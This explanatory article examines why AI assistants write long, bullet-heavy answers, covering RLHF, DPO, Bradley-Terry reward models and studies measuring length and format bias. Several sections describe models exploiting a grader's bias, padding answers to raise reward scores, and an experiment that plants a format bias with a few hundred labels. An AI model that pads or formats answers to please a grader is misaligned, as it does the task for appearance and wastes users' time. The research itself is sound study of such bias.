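# Long answers, bullet lists and reward-model bias in AI assistants

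## How preference training works and the question it raises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to write long answers with headings, bullet lists and bold type. Developers train these systems partly by adjusting them to produce answers that a grader scores more highly. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers. All three tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Researchers have reported since 2020 that answers grow longer during this training, but Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, point out that earlier work largely dismissed the growth as a by-product of the training algorithm.

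The habit shows even on small questions. If someone asks why humans crave sugar, two plain sentences will do:

For most of human evolution, sugar was a scarce, rich source of energy, so people who liked it ate better and survived more often. People still like sugar, though it is now cheap and plentiful.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reproduces a longer reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The reply opens with a heading on evolutionary and biological reasons, followed by two bold labels, one for survival and one for the brain's reward system, each with three bullets. A later heading introduces the mismatch between old instincts and modern diets. Even with a passage cut out, the reply runs to about 130 words. Unlike the two-sentence answer, it mentions the brain's dependence on glucose, the release of dopamine and the rarity of sweet poisonous plants.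 But the gist is the same, and the question did not call for an outline. Why do assistants tend to answer with an outline?

### From base model to assistant

To build an assistant, developers first train a language model to predict text. The model processes a vast stock of books, web pages, code and forum threads, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. If the document so far is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the document were an exam paper.

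*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The model picks up whatever the examples have in common, including their length and layout, so an assistant can have a style before anyone has compared two of its answers.

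The contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs, each labeled with the winner, are called preference data. Developers collect them because judging answers is easier than writing them, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training. In an example on one of his slides, the annotator prefers a longer answer, which adds the Eiffel Tower and the year 987, to the single word "Paris". The label doesn't show whether the annotator chose it for the extra facts or the extra length. Labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

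The developers then fit a reward model to the labels. They take the SFT model, remove its last layer and have it output a single number for any prompt and answer. To connect these scores with the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write *r*(A) for the score of answer A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

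The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding a constant to every answer's score changes nothing. Lambert stresses that each answer's single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

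In the last stage, the reward model replaces the contractors. The language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), but other algorithms can be used instead.

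A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a model that chases its score without restraint can end up with strange text that scores well and pleases nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the SFT model. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

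where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much more probable the model in training makes its own answers than the starting model would have made them, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over answers. The number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among answers of the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

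The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO can also push the model towards verbosity, which happens whenever the preferred answers are systematically longer.

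RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, and they can change a model's style in ways that are easy to see. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is. Both come from Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, one after SFT alone and the other after SFT and DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of prose. The DPO answer covers similar ground but uses a numbered list of five techniques with bold labels, then four bulleted applications and four numbered challenges. This is only an illustration from one prompt, and a mild one, since the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length.

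### How a score that favours length teaches padding

*Length bias* is a grader's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a known property of reward models, which give longer responses higher rewards regardless of quality. A longer answer is often a better one, though, and a grader that rewards the added information is not biased. *Format bias* is a preference for lists, headings, bold type or emoji beyond what they do for the reader. In practice the two occur together, and Lambert's textbook calls both "chattiness".

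Suppose a reward model with a length bias scores each answer as its quality plus 0.01 per token. Answer A has 100 tokens and a quality of 1.0, so it scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Answer B makes the same points in 150 tokens, with some repetition, and has a quality of 0.8, so it scores 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. The probability that B wins is σ(0.3), or 0.57, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the length term it would be σ(−0.2), or 0.45, so the bias makes the worse answer more likely to win than the better one.

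A shift from 0.45 to 0.57 looks modest, and among human raters it would be: the better answer would still win 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning, however, does not reproduce the odds of a comparison. It searches for whatever scores highest, and Rafailov and colleagues give the exact form of the model that maximises reward minus KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

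The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Let β be 0.1, and let the starting model be equally likely to write A or B. The best possible model is then about 20 times as likely to write B as A, since e^(0.3/0.1) ≈ 20. Without the length term, it would be about seven times as likely to write A as B, so a slight bias in the grader's scores greatly changes how often the model writes each answer.

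The example also shows why the habit takes the form of padding. At 0.01 per token, 100 extra tokens add as much to the score as a full point of quality. A 20-token closing summary adds 0.2, so it raises the score unless it lowers quality by at least that much. A better argument or a missing fact would raise the score too, but the model may not be able to produce either, whereas it can nearly always restate a point or add a caveat. If quality stays constant, every seven extra tokens roughly double the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Growth stops only when the added text harms quality enough, when answers of that length are too rare in the starting model, or when the developer imposes a limit. Real reward models do not add up quality and tokens this neatly, but they also reward padding wherever the score rises with length faster than the content justifies. In *Lecture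 9*, Lambert judges length to be the easiest feature to over-optimise.

The KL penalty limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. A larger β would have shrunk the factor of 20. But the penalty applies to any drift from the starting model, and writing longer answers can add little to it. When a model keeps writing sentences that the starting model would also have found likely, the penalty comes mainly from the points where the starting model would have stopped. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* adds that a model has enough parameters to change substantially while still satisfying the constraint on the data where developers measure it.

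A reward model can learn a length term from its training data without anyone intending it. Lambert's textbook suggests that raters who judge quickly may favour longer answers, which can feel more thorough or trustworthy at a glance. The preference can also come from other models. According to Interconnects, most popular preference datasets in 2024 relied on a model such as GPT-4 to choose the better answers, and GPT-4 favoured long answers in a style like its own. Even when every label is fair, if the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model may use length as a shortcut and then reward it where the extra words add nothing.

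Answers still grow longer with training in recent systems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that when researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against a reward model with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its average answer on a set of test prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper attributes the doubling to the model exploiting a length bias.

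### Three claims and two readings

The explanation so far bundles together three claims that need different evidence:

- Assistants write at length, and with a great deal of formatting.
- Graders reward length and formatting beyond what the content earns.
- The reward causes the habit.

Researchers can test whether assistants write at length by counting words and bullets and comparing the counts with a sensible baseline. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already noticed that InstructGPT could give "long hedging answers to simple questions", but that doesn't show whether graders prefer such answers. To establish a bias in graders, researchers have to show them answers that differ in length or layout but have the same content. This is hard because a longer text nearly always contains something that the shorter one lacks. To test whether the bias causes assistants to write this way, researchers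 have to change what the grader rewards, leave the rest of the training alone, and see whether the answers change.

Either of the first two claims could be true without the causal one. If the contractors who write the SFT examples all favour headings and thorough coverage, the assistant would write that way even under a neutral grader. Or a reward model could have a strong length bias, but the developer could set β so high that the assistant barely moves from its starting point. The two could also share a cause. If many users like full answers, as they seem to, developers may write long examples for that reason while raters independently reward long answers. Still, some strong evidence supports the causal claim, including the finding by Singhal and colleagues that added length accounts for much of what RLHF gains in reward.

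Even if the reward does cause the habit, there is still a question about what exactly the training has changed. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have recently proposed a theory of AI assistants that addresses this, called the persona selection model. In their account, a base model has learned to simulate many characters, because predicting human text requires some model of the people who write it and appear in it. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. In the formal version of the theory, pretraining supplies a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, and training on a given answer to a prompt gives more weight to the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have answered that way. To predict the effect of a training example, one therefore asks what sort of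 character would give that answer. Marks and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the theory fully explains an assistant's behavior.

On one reading, the long answer about sugar expresses a trait of the Assistant persona. Each time training rewards a thorough, well-organised reply, it adds weight to the hypothesis that the Assistant is a conscientious explainer, perhaps a patient teacher or a consultant who wants to leave nothing out. Such a person writes with headings and bullets. On this reading, the grader's scores helped to select the character, but the habit is part of that character and should fit the rest of its personality.

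The other reading is that the habit is a *grader artifact*, meaning that it exists because a grader scored it highly, not because of any trait of the Assistant persona. On this reading, training made answers longer and list markers more likely, much as in the invented example, where the score included a term for the number of tokens but none for the speaker's character. Training with the same reward model would have produced the same bullets in an Assistant with any other temperament, even a laconic one.

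Training the habit away should have different effects under the two readings. If long, formatted answers express a character trait, rewarding short prose should also change the Assistant's character in other ways, for instance by making it blunter or more reserved. If they are an artifact of the grader, the answers should become shorter and plainer without a change in character.

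## How assistants write compared with base models and people

Whether an answer is too long depends on the question. A point of tax law may need more than three hundred words, but thirty are too many for naming the capital of France. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only prompts for which a very short answer is enough.

Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts. Sixty are empty or too vague to act on, such as a row of emoji or the single word "help". Another 126 ask for one fact, and 118 ask for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, such as "George Orwell" for the question of who wrote *1984*, or a brief request for clarification where the prompt is vague. A response's score is how many characters longer it is than that baseline, not counting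 the symbols that produce headings and bold type. Even "George Orwell wrote 1984." scores 12.

The team tested 76 models without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). They took each model's median excess on each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. The typical excess varied by an order of magnitude between models. The five in this table are all among the ten tersest:

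| Model | Vague or empty prompts | Single facts | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the tersest of all. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave the planet's diameter. Gemini put its extra facts into three bullets, and DeepSeek wrote four labeled bullets and a closing sentence that called Jupiter the king of the planets.

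The same model can be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast adds almost no extra text when the answer is a line of code but about 150 characters when it is a simple fact, while GPT-5.2 is wordiest when the prompt is vague. Borisov and colleagues interpret the long replies to vague prompts as the model tending to offer generic help instead of asking what the user wants. This behavior could come from over-eagerness to help or from training with a grader that marked down clarifying questions.

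YapBench gives only weak evidence that assistants are becoming wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, later ones had slightly higher scores, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this small could easily arise by chance in a sample of 57. YapBench also has no prompts on which a long answer would be useful, so it can't show whether a model that is too wordy on its prompts is also too wordy on hard questions.

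Some of the extra words may be a form of hedging rather than a result of graders' preferences. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Borisov and colleagues, found that GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even when told to be concise. The wordy answers were often less accurate, and they tended to occur where the model showed signs of uncertainty.

### Layout and wording

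The most useful measurements of layout come from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, in which Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model had written a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained the classifier on 10,000 of each assistant's answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They repeated the test with four small open models, in both tuned and base versions.

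The researchers then altered the text to see what the classifier relied on. In one version they deleted punctuation and layout, and in another they also shuffled the remaining words. In a third they kept only the layout and replaced all the text with a placeholder.

| What the classifier saw | Five assistants | Four tuned open models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
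| Words without punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words, shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Layout only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Removing the layout from assistants' answers lowers the accuracy of identifying which assistant wrote them by only two percentage points, so assistants are almost as recognisable from their wording alone. Layout alone, with no readable words, still identifies the right assistant nearly three times out of four. The evidence from wording and layout overlaps heavily.

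These accuracies measure how the assistants differ, not what they have in common. If all five put three bullets in every answer, the bullets wouldn't help tell them apart. Sun and colleagues therefore also counted the layout elements in each answer. GPT-4o tended to put the key point of each numbered item in bold and to add headers, whereas many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers had no bold type or headers. The other three assistants used both more often than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, used both in the sugar answer, which suggests that a developer's models can change in this respect, although a single answer is weak evidence.

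When each prompt included a sentence asking for plain text without lists or bold type, the four tuned open models generally complied, but the classifier still identified them 91.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, it identified them 93.0% of the time. A user can therefore override the default of long, formatted answers with one sentence, but the choice of words is harder to change.

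Layout was little help in classifying the base models' text, with accuracy of 38.5%, not far above guessing. Sun and colleagues think this is because base models tend to write plain text. That is probably true, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the base models were continuing web pages while the tuned models were answering chat prompts. People's formatting also depends on what they are writing, and they use fewer bullets in a news story than in a list of tips.

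### Base models, tuned models and human writers

A better comparison gives every writer the same task. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six language models 500 words of human text and asked them to write the next 500. They then measured 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. Using only these features, a classifier could identify which of the seven sources (six models and the human writers) had produced a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

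The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. An example is "hoping to settle the budget" in "The committee met on Friday, hoping to settle the budget." They used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Llama's base models were closer to the human texts than their tuned versions were.

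Reinhart and colleagues fixed the length at about 500 words and measured linguistic features, so their results don't bear directly on padding or bullets. Their Llama comparison is still relevant because it holds the task constant and changes only the tuning, so the gap between the two versions must come from post-training. But post-training includes both SFT and preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

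Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 base and tuned models with human writers in English and Czech. They used another of Biber's methods, which groups features that tend to occur together into a few dimensions and gives each text a position on each one instead of dozens of separate counts. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts overall. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on a dimension where most other models failed.

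In one comparison, the tuned model's versions of some texts all clustered at about −30 on Biber's first dimension, which runs from conversational to densely informational prose, and about 7.5 on his fourth, which measures overt persuasion. The tuned model had apparently turned those texts into one kind of dense, persuasive exposition. This result is about grammar, but one would expect to find such prose under headings and bullets.

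Davinci-002 may have done well because it had no tuning, or because its training data contained no text from earlier language models. It was the last of the models for which that was true, according to Milička and colleagues. Llama 3.1 is newer and did even better without tuning, so the lack of tuning is the likelier explanation. A ranking of models can also depend on a setting unrelated to training. GPT-3.5 Turbo continued texts very well with some randomness in its choice of words, but came second to last with none.

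*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites a study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, who found that news text from base models already differed from human news text in several respects, including syntax. Text from base models therefore shouldn't be treated as a sample of human writing. The 2026 paper compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from other changes between the two generations, including changes in pretraining data. It also cites Padmakumar and He (2024), who linked RLHF to more homogeneous texts. That finding is closer to evidence about preference training, but it concerns vocabulary.

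Human answers also vary more than an assistant's, partly because many different people write them. *SCAR* (2024) notes that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers often follow a consistent structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while human answers are more varied. This is one of the few direct comparisons of layout, but it isn't based on counts. Essays that people write with a language model are also less personal. Compared with essays people wrote themselves, they had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

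None of these comparisons isolates a single stage of training, but Sun and colleagues ran two experiments with SFT alone. They first trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier that could otherwise tell the two families apart 96.5% of the time was then right only 59.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. They then trained two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on answers from the tuned Llama model and the other on answers from the tuned Gemma model. The classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

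SFT can thus transfer a style from one model to another. Developers often train on text from other models, so the habit of writing long lists could spread between companies this way. But the experiments don't show where the style began, because the models that supplied the answers had already been through full post-training. If a grader's scores led the first of those models to use bullets, SFT could have passed the habit on to later ones. To learn what preference training adds, researchers need to compare a model just before and just after that training, as with the two Tülu 3 answers but on many more prompts.

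### A style that base models already know

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model, such as the chat version of Llama 2, answer a question. At each token, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. If that token ranked first, tuning had not changed the top choice at that position. If it ranked outside the top three, they counted the position as shifted.

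The two models ranked the same token first at roughly three-quarters of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at more than nine in ten. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, connecting words like "However" and the openings of safety warnings. They were more common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model an assistant's style, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

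This method understates changes in layout and length because the base model predicts each token from everything the tuned model has written so far. Suppose the tuned model opens with "Here are five ways to save water:" and a "1." on the next line. Any competent text predictor will continue with a numbered list, so nearly all of the list counts as unshifted, although the base model might never have started one. Similarly, a few shifted tokens can add several paragraphs if they continue the answer where the base model would have stopped.

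In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues got a base model to answer like an assistant without further training. They preceded the user's question with a short description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples of questions and answers. The base model wrote well-organised answers, and with strong base models a GPT-4 judge rated them about as highly as those of tuned versions. The example answers took up the question, went through the points in detail and finished with a summary. The base model was copying this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that it would write this way without the examples, but three examples could hardly have taught it how to write such answers.

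It must have picked up that ability in pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the model can have seen few chatbot answers. But it would have seen a lot of human writing with the same layout. How-to pages number their steps and put the main action in bold. Technical documentation uses headings so that readers can find the paragraph they need, and slides reduce an argument to bullets because a speaker will supply the rest. FAQ pages and revision notes use similar formatting.

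Most of these texts are for people who skim, and their authors can't know what a given reader already understands. But an assistant usually answers one person who has just asked one thing and can ask again. Two people in conversation almost never speak in headings, so tuned models' use of this layout needs an explanation.

Finding the style in base models doesn't show whether the persona reading or the grader-artifact reading is right, because both predict it. Post-training can only select a character that the base model can already simulate, and reinforcement learning can only reward lists that a model sometimes writes.

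### What developers ask for

Long lists still need explaining, because for years developers' written instructions have mostly discouraged them. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asked in May 2024 for answers that are thorough but efficient and free of redundant text. In its published system prompt from May 2025, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to answer very simple questions concisely and to avoid bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list. Since the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, programmers who use OpenAI's models have also been able to set verbosity to low, medium or high.

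A developer has little reason to forbid bullet points in a system prompt unless the model tends to produce them. Such instructions suggest that training led the models to use bullet points more than their developers wanted. Borisov and colleagues ran their tests without a system prompt, so their scores reflect the models' habits before any such correction.

In August 2026, OpenAI changed the model itself. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the update as giving more direct answers with tighter formatting, and shows replies from the updated model beside replies from the older GPT-5.5 Instant. In one example, a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model answers in about 175 words, with labeled bullets for rain, wind and temperature, and warnings about mist, cotton shirts and dangerous surf. The updated model answers in about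 70 words, in plain sentences, that it will be dry but windy. Its reply also includes a weather widget, which presumably provides some of the detail, and still ends with an unrequested offer to watch the forecast.

OpenAI chose this example to advertise the change, so it shows the company's aim rather than the typical effect. The update also made the model more likely to correct users when agreeing would be unhelpful. If the model now seems blunter, outsiders can't tell whether that comes from training for shorter answers or training against flattery.

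OpenAI made similar claims for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI said that answers in technical and coding conversations are slightly shorter, with less jargon and fewer low-value details, but keep their substance. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI supports these claims with selected examples, not a rate measured across tasks. It adds that Anthropic made a comparable promise on the same day, that Claude Opus 5.5 would put the main point earlier in its answers.

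Wu and colleagues reviewed material published by 1 October 2026 on the verbal habits of current models from eight developers. One habit they list is "excessive elaboration", meaning preambles, headings, caveats and restatements. They found plenty of research on older models but very few comparable measurements of the newest ones, so for recent releases they had to rely largely on developers' own statements and on 28 forum posts, reviews and similar items. In one of these, from July 2026, the writer complains that ChatGPT gives long answers that look like documents, but doesn't identify the model. Another, on the wordiness of earlier Claude models, includes prompts and scripts but mixes different effort settings.

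The models also change faster than researchers can test them. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week after GPT-6 Sol. Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch but kept the name, so researchers who used it that week may have tested different models. Wu and colleagues therefore want every study to record the exact version, date and settings. They also want studies to measure the length of the visible answer separately from any reasoning text.

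Shorter answers may not be easier to read. In a forum post from September 2026 that Wu and colleagues discuss, a user of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, complains that its prose is denser and harder to follow than that of earlier GPT models. The user suspects that the model is saving tokens. This is one person's impression, and it can't be checked without the prompts and answers. But a benchmark that counts only surplus characters would have scored such a change as an improvement.

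## What human raters and reward models prefer

The simplest way to look for a bias in preference data is to compare the winning answers with the losing ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this in four datasets for seven features: length, lists, bold type, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. In LMSYS-Arena, users chose between answers from more than 70 language models. GPT-4 picked the winners in AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback. RLHFlow combines older datasets with labels from various sources.

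| Dataset | Pairs | Who chose | Average words, preferred | Average words, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 700,000 | Mixed | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| LMSYS-Arena | 49,865 | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The preferred answers were longer in all four. People and GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with lists, bold type and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emoji and links.

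The gap in length was smallest in UltraFeedback, although GPT-4 supplied those labels too. GPT-4 scored each answer in that dataset on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. The other datasets relied on a general preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, because a grader answering specific questions about content has less opportunity to reward layout.

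Length is a poor guide to any single choice, despite the 20% gap in average length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues (2025) that picking the longer answer matches about 57% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, the source of the LMSYS data, compared with 50% for picking at random. Picking the longer answer does about as well on PRISM, another collection of human choices.

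### Removing the formatting and keeping the words

To test whether layout itself affects a grader's choice, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven open models, selected those with a given feature, such as bold type, and removed that feature while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. This gave them 200 pairs for each feature. A grader with no preference for bold type should choose the bold version about half the time, counting each tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, chance can move that figure by about seven percentage points either way.

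The study tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and six open models. The table gives the share of pairs in which each grader preferred the version with the feature.

| Grader | Bold type | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
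| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven favoured bold type and five favoured lists, while some favoured emoji and others did not. These differences partly match the training data. FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow dataset and showed no preference for emoji or exclamation marks, consistent with that dataset's statistics. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, showed no preference for bold type or lists. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, showed no preference for lists but still chose bold type 98% of the time.

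These percentages show how consistently a grader favours a feature, not how strongly. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for bold type would score the bold version higher in all of these pairs, but the bonus would rarely decide between two answers with different content. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4 chose a worse answer with better formatting, but they present these as examples and don't say how common they are. They also gave the pairs only to models, so their evidence about people still comes from comparing winning and losing answers.

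### How few biased labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues also created a format bias on purpose. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which either answer contained the feature under test. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and ran the 200-pair test again.

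| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Even if the percentages refer to the full 71,600 pairs, 0.14% is about 100 pairs. Adding that many was enough to turn a reward model with no preference for lists into one that chose them in 71.5% of pairs. Adding at most 500 pairs had a similar effect on bold type. Without any added pairs, the model chose bold type 57.5% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues also count as a bias, though in a sample of 200 it is barely distinguishable from chance.

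So few labels can create the bias because the rest of the training data contained no lists, so no example showed a list being rejected. When two answers differ only in that the preferred one has a list, the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the list higher. Ordinary datasets have lists in both preferred and rejected answers, so this experiment shows how easily a reward model can pick up the bias, but not how large the bias usually is.

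The bias then carried over to the language models trained with these reward models. A tuned Llama 3 model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst of each five. They did this with each of four reward models: one without added pairs, one biased towards bold type, one towards lists and one towards both. The Llama model already used a lot of lists and bold type, and it used more after training with any of the four. The size of the increase depended on the reward model. For instance, the one biased towards bold type increased bold type more than the one without added pairs did.

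Only the grader changed, so this is the kind of evidence needed to support the causal claim about format. But the reward model without added pairs also increased the formatting, and the reason may have been that better answers contained more lists, not that the model had a format bias.

Zhang and colleagues found that online DPO and PPO both led to more lists and bold type than ordinary DPO. In ordinary DPO the model learns from answers it wrote before training began, while in the online methods it writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. The comparison used the same reward model and the same 60,000 prompts, starting from a Llama 3 model that used much less formatting. The first online round used 20,000 prompts but produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with all 60,000. In later rounds the model was already writing more lists, so the reward model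 had more of them to score highly.

### Why length is harder to isolate

Unlike removing the bullets from a list, shortening an answer means changing its words. Zhang and colleagues left length out of their paired test, so their only evidence on length is the averages given above. Such averages can show a large effect where there is none.

Suppose a reward model ignores length and gives one point for each correct fact. If the long answers in a dataset contain five correct facts on average and the short ones two, the long answers will score three points higher on average, even though padding would add nothing to their scores. More data of the same kind won't show whether the model rewards length or facts, because the longer answers will still contain more correct facts.

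In AlpacaEval, one answer in every pair comes from GPT-4 and the other from one of 258 systems. If the weaker systems write shorter answers, the winners will be longer on average even if length doesn't affect the judge's choices.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, state the difference formally. The naive estimate of a feature's effect is the average reward of answers that have the feature minus the average reward of those that don't. The quantity one wants is the average treatment effect,

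$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where *R* is the reward, *X* a prompt, *Y*(1) an answer with the feature and *Y*(0) the same answer without it. A dataset almost never contains both.

Differences between prompts distort the naive estimate further. Reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores on different prompts should compare. If a reward model gives higher scores on prompts that call for long answers, length and reward will correlate across the dataset, even if length has no effect on how the model scores answers to any one prompt.

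Lamparth and colleagues measured both correlations for five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored them all. When the researchers pooled the answers to all the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value. Among answers to the same prompt, it averaged only 0.10. The table shows the within-prompt correlations for AlpacaEval and for a set of school maths problems.

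| Reward model | Open-ended prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.01 |
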